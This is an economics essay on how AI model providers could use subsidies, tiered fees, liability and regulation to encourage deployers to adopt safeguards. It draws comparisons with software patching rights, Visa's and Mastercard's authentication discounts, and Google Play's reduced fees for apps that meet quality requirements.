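A flat grant covers the cost exactly and gives nobody a reason to fake sessions. The provider could pay it by taking $5,000 off the fixed fee of any deployer with the safeguard, leaving the price per session unchanged. But a deployer with only 500 sessions a month would get the same grant, which works out to $10 per session. The capped rate offers only $125 to a deployer that small, so that deployer drops out. The tiered rate also limits overpayment, but it still pays a large deployer a little for each further session.

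If this safeguard prevents 8 cents of harm per session, as the refund check did, it isn't worth its cost for a deployer with 20,000 sessions. The flat grant, the tiered rate and both 25-cent rates would still pay for it. The last scheme in the table avoids this by using the same 8-cent rate that suited the refund check. It also caps the subsidy at the safeguard's cost, so no deployer gets more than it spends.

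To use that scheme, the provider has to know both the harm and the cost. If costs differ between deployers, a cap of $5,000 is too low for some of them. A price of 5 cents per session also makes faking profitable again, and the smallest deployer in the table could fake 42,500 sessions to reach the cap.

Caps, tiers and grants also let a deployer collect more by splitting its sessions across accounts. A deployer with 1,000,000 sessions could split itself into ten accounts with 100,000 each, buy the safeguard once and collect $50,000. To prevent this, the provider would need to know which accounts belong to the same company and run the same product. Under a uniform rate, the deployer receives the same total however it divides its sessions.

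A uniform rate works well when the cost of a safeguard grows with use. If a filter adds a tenth of a cent of computing to every session, a payment of a tenth of a cent per session covers it for deployers of any size. If a safeguard also has a fixed cost, the provider could cover that with a grant and the running cost with a usage-based rate.

### Charging for the right to delay patches

*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2019) proposes a similar choice of plans to get customers to behave more safely. Software companies would charge customers for "patching rights", the right to decide whether to install security updates. Customers who give up this right would pay a lower price, and the company would update their software automatically.

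Many customers don't install patches even when they are free. Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw in March 2017. Two months later, according to August and colleagues, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers that hadn't installed it. An unpatched computer also endangers others, since attacks can spread through it, and its owner has no reason to take that harm into account.

In the model, customers who keep the right can test and install each patch themselves, which is expensive, or skip patches and risk an attack. The risk grows with the number of unpatched customers. Customers who give up the right avoid most of the work but face the chance that an untested patch crashes their system. Customers who value the software most lose the most in a crash, so they tend to pay to keep the right and patch carefully. Some customers with less at stake, who would otherwise have stayed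 unpatched, take the cheaper plan and give up the right.

August and colleagues plot a case in which the most enthusiastic customer values the software at 1. Patching the software themselves costs customers 0.5, while automatic updating costs them 0.1 plus expected crash losses of 55% of the software's value. When attacks are very damaging, their formulas give a price of 0.25 with patching rights and 0.175 without. The company's profit is about 15% higher than with a single price, and fewer customers go unpatched.

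However, the best single price would also have been 0.175, so the safer customers pay less than the others but no less than they would have under a single price. August and colleagues show that in some cases both new prices are higher than the single price. A "discount" for AI deployers with safeguards could likewise be a surcharge on deployers without them.

Total welfare falls slightly in the case above, because some customers stop using the software and others accept crash losses greater than careful patching would have cost them. It rises when automatic updating costs too much for anyone to choose it at a single price, but little enough that a discount persuades some customers to. Losses from attacks can also rise even though fewer computers are unpatched, if the customers who now skip patches have more to lose.

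August and colleagues contrast their scheme with rebates that help customers pay for patching. Earlier research found such rebates effective, but not worth offering to customers with little at stake when patching is expensive. Their scheme instead offers those customers a cheaper plan with a less costly safeguard. An AI provider could similarly charge high-cost deployers less if they let it run a standard filter on their traffic. That might protect customers better than the smaller plan in the menu, under which these deployers buy only one unit of their own expensive safeguards.

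Such a plan would also be easier to check. The software company installs the patches itself, so it only has to make sure that customers on the cheaper plan stay connected and accept them. A provider that ran the filter on its own servers would have similarly little to check, but it would have no such control over a deployer's lawyers or review staff.

### Deployers that compete

The menu is based on the assumption that one deployer's sessions don't affect another's. Yu and colleagues leave the case of nearby restaurants with different owners to future work, because users would then compare both the food and the equipment. Tsoy models competing deployers but gives them all the same costs, so that model can't show how a menu would work.

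The case for a subsidy is weaker when deployers that use the same provider compete with each other. Suppose a share *d* of the sessions that a safeguard attracts would otherwise have gone to these rivals. The provider would have had the side benefit from those sessions anyway, and a rival would have earned the margin. Each session the safeguard attracts is then worth an average of 20(1 − *d*) cents to all the companies together, rather than 20 cents. The deployer already earns a margin of 10 cents, so the best subsidy is 10 − 20*d* cents. It falls to 5 cents if a quarter of the sessions come from these rivals, and to zero if half do. Sessions won from deployers on other providers' models still count in full for this provider.

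Competition also makes the fees harder to set, because what a deployer will pay depends on which plans its rivals choose. Under the menu, a low-cost deployer has 260,000 sessions and a high-cost one has 140,000. Suppose 20,000 of the low-cost deployer's sessions would otherwise have gone to a high-cost rival. The rival loses $2,000 in margin, so it will pay only 10 for the smaller plan. The lower fee makes that plan more attractive to low-cost deployers, so the provider has to cut the fee on the larger plan from 34 to 32. The provider's average profit falls from 30 to 27, partly because it now pays a subsidy on sessions that the high-cost deployer would have brought in without one.

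## When the provider must also invest and keep its promise

In all these examples, as in the restaurant model, only the buyer invests and the seller just sets prices. But a model provider also has safety work to do, such as screening requests and fixing faults that deployers report. It does much of this work after a deployer has signed.

The charge-with-subsidy tariff removes one of the provider's reasons to improve the model. At a charge of *p*, the provider gains *p* + *φ* − *ξ* from each session. Setting *p* = *ξ* − *φ* makes this zero, so the provider earns the same fixed fee whether the deployer has 100,000 sessions or 300,000. It may still improve the model for its own chatbot or its other customers, but it gains nothing from the extra sessions the improvement brings this deployer.

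### Splitting the value of a session

Suppose the provider can spend *E* on safeguards that attract customers to the travel agency's chatbot just as well as the agency's own spending *I* does:

*y* = 100 + 40√*I* + 40√*E*.

As before, *y* is in thousands of sessions a month, spending is in thousands of dollars, and the formula is invented. A session is worth 20 cents to the two companies together, and the charge determines how they split it. Each company then spends according to its own share:

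| Charge per session | Agency's share | Provider's share | Agency spends | Provider spends | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0 | $0.20 | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.15 | 1 | 9 | 42 |
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| −$0.05 | $0.15 | $0.05 | 9 | 1 | 42 |
| −$0.10 | $0.20 | $0 | 16 | 0 | 36 |

The full subsidy, which was the best tariff when only the agency invested, is now worse than charging the serving cost of 5 cents. All five charges lead to 260,000 sessions, but reaching that number costs least when the companies split the spending evenly, because the first few thousand dollars each company spends attract the most customers.

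The best charge depends on whose safeguards attract more use. It would be −6 cents if provider spending brought in half as many sessions as the same amount of agency spending, and +6 cents if it brought in twice as many. When both bring in the same number, the best charge is zero, which is also the lowest price that gives the agency no reason to fake sessions. The price floor that cost the companies $4,000 a month in the earlier example therefore costs them nothing here.

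Even so, $44,000 is well short of the ideal. If each company spent $16,000, the chatbot would have 420,000 sessions and the joint gain would be $52,000. But each company would spend that much only if it earned 20 cents from every session, and they can't both earn that because a session is worth only 20 cents in total.

### Contracts where both sides can shirk

The same problem arises in computer security, where companies hire outside firms to protect their networks. The client and the security firm must each make an effort that the other can't fully observe. Under the usual contract, the security firm pays the client a refund after a breach. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, show that such a contract can't lead both sides to make the ideal effort. For example, if a breach costs the client $100,000 and the refund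 is $40,000, the client has $60,000 at stake and the security firm $40,000. To make the ideal effort, each would need the full $100,000 at stake.

Lee and colleagues propose a contract that covers the security firm and at least two clients, and show that it can lead everyone to make the ideal effort. The travel agency example suggests how another client can help. Suppose a hotel chain has the same numbers as the agency and gets separate safeguards from the provider. For each of the agency's sessions, the provider pays the agency the usual 10 cents and collects 20 cents from the hotel chain. The agency and the provider then each earn 20 cents from the session. The hotel chain's decisions don't change, because it can't affect how many sessions the agency has. The hotel chain's own sessions work the same way, with the agency paying the 20 cents.

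If the agency and the hotel chain each ran 420,000 sessions a month, each would owe the provider $84,000 a month for the other's sessions. The provider would return enough of this money as a fixed payment to make the deal worthwhile for them. However, few companies would agree to pay more whenever an unrelated business grows. The provider and the agency could also cheat the hotel chain by faking sessions, each of which would bring them 20 cents and cost 5 cents in computing.

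A simpler solution is for the provider to do its safety work before the agency signs. A safer model makes the contract worth more to the agency, so the provider can charge a higher fixed fee. If the agency would earn nothing without the contract, the most it would pay under the full subsidy is

36 + 8√*E*

thousand dollars a month. A provider that can charge this much spends the ideal $16,000. If the two companies bargain and split the gain equally, the provider collects only half of what its work adds, so it spends $4,000 and the joint gain is $48,000.

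The tariff therefore mainly discourages work after the contract is signed. Renewing the contract often would help, because each new fee would reflect how good the model had become.

### Competing deployers and bargained fees

Tsoy also assumes that the provider invests first, choosing how much safety data to collect before it bargains with each deployer over the price of access. The deployers then collect data of their own and compete for customers. The provider bears no direct loss from accidents and gets no side benefit from use, so it collects safety data only because it can charge more for a safer model.

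Each deployer aims for a certain total amount of safety data and collects whatever the provider's data doesn't already supply. If the provider has *n* examples, which are worth *n*^*ρ* of the deployer's own, the deployer collects

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*), where *k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

The target *k*ₘ is higher when data can reduce more of the accident costs (*b*) and when the deployer's profit is more sensitive to its costs (*A*). It is lower when each example costs more (*λ*). The number *β* measures how quickly accidents decline as data grows.

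Competition generally makes this target higher than would be best for the industry's total profit, as in the earlier example with two agencies. It can even be higher than would be best for the companies and their customers together, leaving aside direct harm from accidents. With *m* deployers whose products are substitutes to a degree *γ* between 0 and 1, this happens if

*γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* > 2.

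Two deployers never meet this condition. Three meet it when *γ* is above about 0.78, and ten when it is above about 0.42.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Suppose an example costs the provider $1 and an agency $100, *ρ* is one half, and there are two agencies, each of which wants at least 100 examples. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, each agency can collect 100 fewer of its own. This costs the provider $10,000 and saves the agencies $20,000 in total, which is the largest net saving the three companies can achieve together. But if bargaining power is equal, the provider recovers only half of the agencies' savings through its fees, so it collects only 2,500 examples, and the net saving falls from $10,000 to $7,500.

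These figures apply to what Tsoy calls a subscription, in which the deployer pays the serving cost for each use plus a fixed sum. If the provider instead profits from a higher price per token, it collects only about 2,200 examples when *γ* is 0.5. The higher price weakens an agency against its rival, so each dollar the provider gains costs the agency about $1.07, and the provider can't bargain for as much. With three agencies and *γ* at 0.8, each dollar costs the agency about $1.30, and the provider collects about 40% less data than under a subscription.

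In these cases, the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the product less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. The provider affects total safety only if it collects so much data that deployers stop collecting their own. This is more likely when there are many deployers, because the same data serves all of them.

Like the charge-with-subsidy tariff, a subscription leaves the provider with no profit on an extra session. The provider still invests under a subscription because it does so before the bargaining. Tsoy doesn't consider prices below serving cost or safety work done after the fees are set.

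The economic model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that deployers are identical, that enforcement is perfect, and that AI doesn't let any deployer drive its rivals out of business. In an appendix where deployers' costs differ, the provider behaves similarly. The economic model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful, which may be true of training on cancellation terms but not of a filter that declines legal questions.

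### Subsidies for safety data

Tsoy considers subsidies that a regulator pays on safety investment, regardless of usage. A subsidy to deployers makes products safer as long as the deployers collect some of the data themselves. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to data, halving the cost of an agency's examples raises its target by about 41%. But the subsidy also leads the provider to collect less, because each example it provides now saves the agencies less money. In the example with two agencies, the provider would cut its collection from 2,500 examples to 625.

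If the regulator instead paid half of the provider's costs, the provider would collect the ideal 10,000 examples. The agencies would then collect less, so the products would be no safer, but the total cost would fall. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of such a subsidy by taxing the companies. In the example, the subsidy would cost $5,000, and the companies would still be $2,500 better off if they repaid all of it.

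Some governments already subsidise computing, a related cost. According to Qian and colleagues, Beijing's municipal government has committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidise computing for companies that offer services based on large AI models. In their model, which is about product quality rather than safety, subsidies for the computing used to adapt an AI model help consumers only when computing or data preparation is cheap.

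### When a weak safety rule backfires

A regulator could also require deployers to meet a minimum level of safety. Laufer and colleagues show that this can make products less safe if the minimum is low and applies only to deployers.

In the earlier example from their model, the developer took 30% of revenue, each unit of safety brought in 100, and the specialist added 35 units at a cost equal to the square of that number. If the developer's costs follow the same formula, it contributes 15 units before the specialist starts work, for a total of 50. The table shows what happens under two kinds of rule:

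| Rule | Developer's units | Specialist's units | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 35 | 50 | 1,275 | 2,275 |
| Finished product must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 1,470 | 1,029 |
| Developer must reach 16, finished product 52 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 1,304 | 2,344 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 35 units whatever the developer does. If the developer contributed nothing, total safety would fall to 35 and the developer would lose revenue. But under a minimum of 49, the specialist has to make up almost everything the developer leaves out, so the developer saves the whole cost of its safety work and loses only its share of the revenue from one unit. In this example, any minimum between 42.5 and 50 makes the product less safe than no rule at all. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the two firms share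 revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

Rules that apply to both companies can make the product safer and leave both companies richer. The developer and the specialist would each like the other to do a little more, but without a rule, the specialist has no reason to keep a promise to do more once the developer has done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies call for regulation.

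Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simplified cost formula and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The formulas show why the results differ. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total, so they already make up for anything the provider leaves out. A minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount, so it makes up for what the developer leaves out only when a rule forces it to.

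Which model fits better depends on the safeguard. The agency might write more test questions about refunds if the provider had written fewer, as in Tsoy's model. But if the agency employs one lawyer for a fixed number of hours, it will probably add about the same amount of safety whatever the provider does. In that case, a provider that required a minimum level of safeguards for access would be as tempted to cut its own safety work as it would be under a weak law.

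### Making the provider liable

Liability can give the provider a reason to invest after signing, even in safeguards that don't increase use. Suppose a change to the model would cost the provider $4,000 a month and reduce the harm to outsiders from 10 cents per session to 6 cents. With 260,000 sessions a month, this would prevent $10,400 of harm. If customers don't notice the change, a per-session charge of any size gives the provider no reason to make it. If the provider had to pay for half of the harm, the change would save it $5,200 a month, more than the change costs. If it had to pay for only a third, the change would save it about $3,500, and the provider wouldn't make it.

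Liability would also lower the provider's side benefit, as with the lawsuits considered earlier. A provider that paid for half the remaining harm would owe 3 cents per session on average, so the best subsidy would fall from 10 cents to 7.

In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the provider has no effect on safety investment or profits. The provider raises its fees to cover the new cost, and deployers can afford them because their own liability has fallen by the same amount. In this version of the model, the two sides also agree on the deployer's safety investment when they bargain over fees, so the provider must be able to check it. In the example above, liability changes the provider's behaviour because the fee is already set when the provider decides whether to improve the model.

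New liability has two opposing effects in Tsoy's model. It raises investment to the extent that safety work can prevent the accidents. But liability for accidents that nobody can prevent makes AI less profitable, which reduces use and investment.

US lawmakers have proposed expanding providers' liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

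The SAFE AI Act might not help the agency's customers much. A model that cancelled a stranger's booking would probably count as acting against a third party, but a chatbot that misquoted refund terms to the agency's own customer might not. Hashim and colleagues also note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Cutting the rate after the safeguards are built

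The deployer also has to trust the provider to keep paying the subsidy. If the agency pays for safeguards month by month, it can respond to a lower subsidy by spending less. But it has to pay for some safeguards up front, such as software that loads the current booking conditions. Once the agency has paid for these, the provider can lower the subsidy without losing them, a problem economists call hold-up.

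Suppose the agency pays $192,000 at the start of the year for safeguards that would otherwise have cost it $16,000 a month. With a subsidy of 10 cents a session and a fixed fee of $25,000 a month, it expects to make $132,000 over the year. If the provider then ends the subsidy, the agency earns $26,000 a month from its 260,000 sessions, which leaves $1,000 after the fee, and it loses $180,000 over the year. But if the safeguards work only with this provider's model, the agency will stay, because it would lose that $1,000 a month by leaving.

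Being able to switch providers only partly protects the agency. If the safeguards worked just as well with another provider that charged 5 cents a session, the agency could leave and earn $13,000 a month. Its current provider would have to let it keep at least that much, but $156,000 over a year still wouldn't cover the safeguards. An agency that expected this would plan on earning 5 cents a session rather than 20, and would spend the equivalent of $1,000 a month on safeguards instead of $16,000.

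Xie has a general version of this problem, in which developers build AI agents on a platform that can't commit to its future fees. Once the developers have invested, the platform raises its fees until they keep only what their work would earn elsewhere. If each unit of investment would earn *r* elsewhere and *e* units cost *ce*²/2, a developer invests *e* = *r*/*c*. If the platform also pays a subsidy of *s* per unit, investment becomes

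*e* = (*r* + *s*)/*c*,

as long as the law protects the subsidy from clawback. With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 4, two of the values in Xie's simulations, a developer invests 0.2 without a subsidy and 0.4 with a protected subsidy of 0.8. If the platform could take the money back, for example through higher fees, the developer would expect to gain nothing from the subsidy and would still invest 0.2.

Xie's subsidy is a payment for investment. A usage-linked subsidy is easier to cut, because the provider pays it session by session, long after the agency has spent its money. A grant paid when the work is finished would avoid this problem, but the provider would then have to check the work instead of counting sessions.

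Xie also argues that platforms should not price on usage alone. An agent that checks permissions may handle few requests but allow many other agents to complete their tasks. A subsidy based on such an agent's own usage would be very small, but Xie suggests that it could merit lower fees or development support because of what it adds to the whole platform.

### Guaranteed rates and the option to leave

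A provider could guarantee its rate for a fixed period. How long the guarantee has to last depends on how quickly the safeguard pays for itself. Suppose a safeguard costs the agency $60,000 up front and brings in 50,000 extra sessions a month. With the 10-cent subsidy, the agency earns $10,000 a month from those sessions. If the provider went back to charging 5 cents a session, the agency would earn $2,500 a month from them. To recover its costs within a year, the agency needs the subsidy for at least four months. If the provider could change the rate at a month's notice, the agency could count on only $37,500 in the first year.

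A guarantee is risky for the provider because the provider's side benefit, *φ*, may change. If *φ* fell from 15 cents to 3 after signing, the provider would lose 12 cents on every session, or $31,200 a month at 260,000 sessions. Xie notes that a platform may also have good reasons to change its terms, such as higher computing costs or an agent that has become unsafe.

Xie instead proposes making it easier for developers to leave. The platform would let them take their workflows, test results and performance records to a competitor, so it could still change its fees but could not take away everything their investment had earned. In the simulations, full portability raises *r* from 0.8 to 2.8 and investment from 0.2 to 0.7 if the new platform gives full credit for the records. If it gives only half credit, investment rises to 0.45, the same as under a binding promise on fees that adds 1 to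 *r*.

Portability has drawbacks too, because rivals gain from work done on the original platform and records can be out of date or contain private data. Xie finds that a platform should combine the two kinds of protection so that a little more protection of either kind would cost it the same. The platform should rely more on portability when its own costs change often, and more on fee promises when records are hard to transfer safely.

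The travel agency could fairly easily take its refund questions and booking conditions to another provider. But it might need to rebuild filters it had tuned to the old model, and a record of few incidents with that model wouldn't prove that the new one was safe.

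## Card networks and Google Play: lower fees for verified effort

Shops that take card payments and developers that sell apps can already get lower fees by doing work that benefits others. The discounts apply to each transaction, so the total savings grow with use, but a business gets them only if its work passes a check.

### Visa's discount for customer data

When someone orders online, the bank that issued the card has to decide within moments whether the buyer is the cardholder. It often gets this wrong. According to Visa's *Power better e-commerce performance with the Digital Commerce Authentication Program (DCAP)*, fraud rates are six times as high online as in person, and approval rates are 6.5% lower. The shop could help because it has information the bank lacks, such as which device the order came from.

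Under DCAP, the shop sends the buyer's device identifier, IP address, email address and full billing address with the order. Visa checks the data and passes them to the bank with a risk score. Visa told merchants in March 2026 that the programme would start in the United States on 18 April.

The reward is a cut in interchange, the fee that a shop's payment company pays to the cardholder's bank and often passes on to the shop. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists a cut of 0.10% of the sale for sending the data, 0.05% for using network tokens (substitute numbers that stand in for the real card number) and 0.15% for doing both. Visa also introduced a 0.05% fee on payments that carry the data, so the shop's net gain is 0.05% for sending the data alone and 0.10% for doing both. The payment company Stripe gives the same net figures, as does its competitor Checkout.com in *What is Visa's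 Digital Commerce Authentication Program (DCAP)?*

For shops that already used tokens, the programme is less generous than it looks. Stripe says that the token discount used to be about 0.10%, and that Visa halved it in the same month. On a $100 order, the net discounts are:

| The shop uses | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens only | $0.10 | $0.05 |
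| Data only | $0 | $0.05 |
| Both | $0.10 | $0.10 |

A shop that uses tokens must now also send the data to keep the 10 cents it was already getting. This is a mild case of the hold-up problem, since these shops had built their token systems before the rate fell. Stripe also warns that the new rates aren't guaranteed and that a shop can lose its place in the programme if its data fall short.

A shop could earn the DCAP discount and still pay more than it did the year before, because other fees rose at the same time. Visa's charge for a bundle of online payment services rose from 0.75 to 1.5 cents on a $100 order, though the bundle also grew. CMSPI's *April 2026 U.S. Network Fee Updates* (2026) puts the cost of that month's network fee changes to US merchants at $3.0 billion.

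### Whether five cents matters

The discount covers only consumer credit card payments that the customer starts. It excludes automatic subscription payments, phone orders and instalments, and Checkout.com adds Apple Pay and Google Pay to the exclusions. An online shop with $10 million a year in qualifying sales and no tokens would save $5,000.

Sending the data may earn a shop much more through extra approved orders than through the discount. Visa reports that banks approved payments with the extra data 2.8 percentage points more often than ordinary online payments. For a hypothetical shop that makes $10 on a $100 order, an increase that large would be worth 28 cents per attempted order, more than five times the discount.

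But Visa compared payments from shops that sent the data with payments that lacked it, and those shops may already have had more reliable customers. The payment company Adyen ran a better test, with a control group, for a large travel merchant and found an increase of 1.9 points, but the figure covers only a selected group of US banks. Visa also reports that Square, another payment company, had 29% less fraud on payments with shared data than on standard online payments, again without a control group.

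Stripe says that banks don't all handle requests that include the data consistently, and that some may approve fewer payments as a result. At the same $10 margin, a drop of half a percentage point in approvals would cancel the five cents. Stripe's software therefore sends the data only when it predicts that approvals will hold steady or improve.

Nayyar, in *Helping businesses optimize network costs with the Visa Digital Commerce Authentication Program*, reports that Stripe's customers have saved $18.4 million on an annualised basis since the launch. At a saving of 0.05%, that is roughly $37 billion in payments a year. The number of eligible payments rose eightfold as Stripe helped businesses collect and send the data. Stripe has an interest in the result because it sells this service, but the rise is plausible, since a payment company can build the software once for thousands of shops that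 would not have hired their own programmers to save $5,000.

Visa's incentive varies by market. According to Stripe, Canada was due to get the same net 0.05% from 24 October 2026, while Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America have no financial incentive. The United Arab Emirates has a surcharge on eligible payments sent without the data. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) describes a similar approach by Mastercard, which will charge 0.05% on unauthenticated European payments from January 2027.

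A five-cent surcharge and a five-cent discount give a shop the same incentive to act, but the surcharge leaves it poorer. Comparing uptake across these regions would show how much the money matters.

### Filler data and fines for fraud

When a discount requires only a completed form, people have a reason to fill it in with anything. Visa offered shops lower rates on business card payments if they sent details such as unit costs and freight charges. Under the older programmes, shops could qualify with placeholder data, according to Curbstone's *What are the New Data Requirements Under Visa's CEDP program?* (2025). Visa now uses machine learning to check whether the details are complete and correct.

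Visa also changed when merchants get the discount. According to TabaPay's *Commercial Enhanced Data Program 2026 Update* (2026), merchants with a record of good data get the lower rate at once, while others wait for Visa to check their data. PayPal says Visa shortened this wait in March 2026 from 10–15 days to 7–12 days. Visa also began to expel merchants that were "gaming the system".

DCAP has similar rules. TabaPay's *Digital Commerce Authentication Program* gives examples of data that fail, such as a generic email address or "unknown" in place of an internet address. A shop that keeps sending such data can lose access to the programme. But Visa doesn't report why a payment missed the discount, so an honest shop may have trouble finding a fault in its software.

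All of this concerns the quality of the data rather than how careful the merchant is. Visa charges separately for fraud and disputed payments, much like the incident charge considered earlier. According to PayPal, a merchant whose fraud and dispute ratio reaches 1.5% has faced a fine of $8 per case since April 2026. The threshold was previously 2.2%.

If the fine covers every case, a shop with 10,000 online payments a month would owe nothing for 149 cases and $1,200 for 150. Below the threshold, the fine gives the shop no reason to improve, although it still bears its own fraud losses.

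### Who pays for the card discount

Interchange goes to the cardholder's bank, as Visa (2025) notes in its US fee schedule. So when Visa cuts interchange by 0.10%, the banks lose that income and Visa collects the new 0.05% fee. On a $100 order without tokens, the bank gives up 10 cents, and the shop and Visa each get 5 cents of it.

The bank may still gain overall, because it gets data that should reduce its fraud losses. It would break even if the data prevented 10 cents of its own losses per $100. Whether the shop receives its share depends on its contract. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, notes that the discount depends on the shop's payment provider.

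Visa can set the rate for a discount that mostly costs other companies money. In the tariff for restaurants, by contrast, the game company pays the subsidy out of its own advertising income. An AI provider that sells access directly would also have to fund its own subsidy, because it has no third party to cover the cost.

### SecureCode: a discount and a shift of liability

Mastercard tried a much larger discount in 2005 for SecureCode, a system in which online shoppers entered a private code that their bank checked. Visa had a rival system, Verified by Visa. Both networks were disappointed by how few shops had adopted the systems, according to Digital Transactions' *Deep Interchange Cuts for SecureCode Could Hike Merchant Enrollment*, and shops complained that the technology was expensive to install.

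From 1 October 2005, Mastercard cut interchange for shops that adopted SecureCode. The shop didn't have to wait for the banks to join, and it paid slightly less if the customer's bank had not. With the reported rates, the fees on an $80 order were:

| | Shop not enrolled | Only shop enrolled | Shop and bank enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $1.66 | $1.40 | $1.48 |
| Debit card | $1.47 | $0.99 | $1.07 |
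| Who bears covered fraud | Shop | Shop | Bank |

The 48-cent saving on a debit order was a third of the fee. DCAP saves a net 4 cents on an $80 credit card order without tokens. The 8-cent difference between the last two columns is a 0.10% bonus for banks that joined, so Mastercard was paying both sides to invest.

Mastercard also raised the credit card rate by 0.05 percentage points for shops that didn't enroll. If shops were the only ones to enroll, the banks lost 0.27 cents of interchange on each dollar of credit sales from an enrolled shop and gained 0.05 cents on each dollar from other shops. The banks would have collected more in total until enrolled shops made up about 16% of online credit card sales. An AI provider could pay for a safeguard discount with a similar small surcharge on deployers without the safeguard, as long as those deployers didn't leave.

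The last row of the table shows a separate incentive, a shift in who bears fraud losses. Normally an online shop loses the money when a customer disputes a fraudulent order. Mastercard moved some of this liability to the bank if both the shop and the bank took part. Visa moved it whether or not the bank had enrolled, but offered a discount of only 0.10%, up from 0.05% in its first version.

Digital Transactions' *Online Merchants, Issuers Begin to Respond to SecureCode Incentives* reports that the number of merchants participating in SecureCode rose by a third, from 48,000 in spring 2005 to 64,230 by the end of November. CardinalCommerce, which sold the software, said that the merchant and the bank both took part in 13% to 15% of SecureCode payments on its systems in the last quarter of 2005, up from under 1% in early 2004.

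It is hard to credit the discount with much of this, because most of the period came before it took effect. CardinalCommerce's chief executive, Michael Keresman, said that the holiday rush had kept most shops busy and that they were only now responding. Payments with both sides enrolled also depended on the banks, which had their own bonus. The networks had already introduced the liability rules by March 2005, so any later growth could be a delayed response to those rules. The figures come from Mastercard and a vendor, and they measure adoption rather than fraud.

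But the two incentives should attract different shops. With both sides enrolled, the credit card discount was worth 0.22% of the sale to every shop, while the liability shift was worth whatever share of sales the shop would have lost to covered fraud. On an $80 order, the discount was worth 18 cents. The shift was worth 8 cents to a shop that would have lost 0.1% of sales to covered fraud, and 80 cents to one that would have lost 1%.

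If the shops that joined after October 2005 had low fraud, the discount would be the more likely cause. Keresman said the discount appealed to merchants "regardless of fraud rates", which fits this explanation, but he was selling the system.

The liability shift also gives a shop less reason to take other precautions, such as calling the buyer about a suspicious order, because the shop no longer bears the cost of fraud. But DCAP doesn't shift any liability, so a shop that sends the data still loses money when a fraudulent order gets through. A law that protected AI deployers from claims once they had installed a standard filter would resemble the liability shift. It would give the travel agency a strong reason to install the filter but less reason to correct its refund answers.

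### Google Play's lower rate

Google Play, the app store for Android phones, used to take up to 30% of what users spent in apps. Feng (2026), in *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*, announced lower fees that began on 30 June in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Google now charges 20% on one-time purchases by users who first installed or updated the app after the change, and 25% on those by earlier users. Payments through Google's own billing system cost another 5% in those regions.

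Since 30 September 2026, developers can get a further fee reduction by joining the Apps Experience Program or, for games, Games Level Up. According to Google, the rate falls from 20% to 15% for new installs and from 25% to 20% for existing ones. Australia joined on the same date, and most of the world follows in September 2027.

Aurash Mahbod, who runs games at Google Play, said in mobilegamer.biz's *Google on its new Play Store fees and that new Level Up* that good experiences across devices require developers to invest, and that the lower rate rewards those who do. This is the same reasoning as in the restaurant model.

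### What Google requires

Google's *AEP guidelines overview* lists the requirements for apps, and Google has a separate list for games. The main ones are:

| | Apps Experience | Games Level Up |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Passkeys or an approved sign-in service; automatic login on a new device | Google's game accounts; progress saved online |
| Google features | Recommendations and content shown in Google Play; functions that AI agents such as Gemini can use | Google's Sidekick overlay, 10 achievements, 5 game statistics, free rewards |
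| Devices | Phones, tablets, foldables, headsets, TVs, cars and watches | Phones, tablets, foldables and PCs, with headsets, TVs and cars from September 2027 |
| Release date | No later than on comparable platforms | The same, except in the EEA |
| Performance | Limits on crashes, freezes and slow screens | Limits on crashes and freezes; 60 frames per second |
| Design and graphics | Dark mode, current emoji, standard menus | Modern graphics software; support for controllers and keyboards |

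Both lists have exemptions. A game that relies on the player's location, for example, doesn't have to run on a television.

Only the sign-in rule is clearly a safeguard. It accepts passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key that a fake website can't trick the user into typing. But Google's *AEP guideline* on sign-in also accepts ten existing services, including Sign in with Google, Apple and Facebook, so an app that already had one of these may have little left to do. The apps list also includes a secure photo picker for apps that need one, and the crash limits make apps more reliable. Neither list has a rule on harmful content, scams or child protection.

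Most of the other rules benefit Google directly. A new game that reaches Android on the same day as rival platforms gives people less reason to buy another phone, and an app that runs on televisions and watches helps Google sell its software to their makers. These are side benefits in the sense of *φ*, and Google designed its requirements to produce them.

### How Google checks

According to Google's *Apps Experience Program*, a developer must submit the app for review, and the lower rate applies only to purchases made after Google approves the app. Google's *Set the new standard for user experience* says the checks may be automated or manual, depending on the rule.

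The crash limits are the easiest to enforce because Google already records crashes on users' phones. For apps, Google requires an average crash rate below 1% on a set of test devices and below 2% on other Android devices with at least 4 gigabytes of memory. For games, it uses the latest 28 days of data and counts only devices on which the game had at least 1,500 sessions. A developer therefore has to keep its app stable after first passing, and can't improve the figure by writing a better report.

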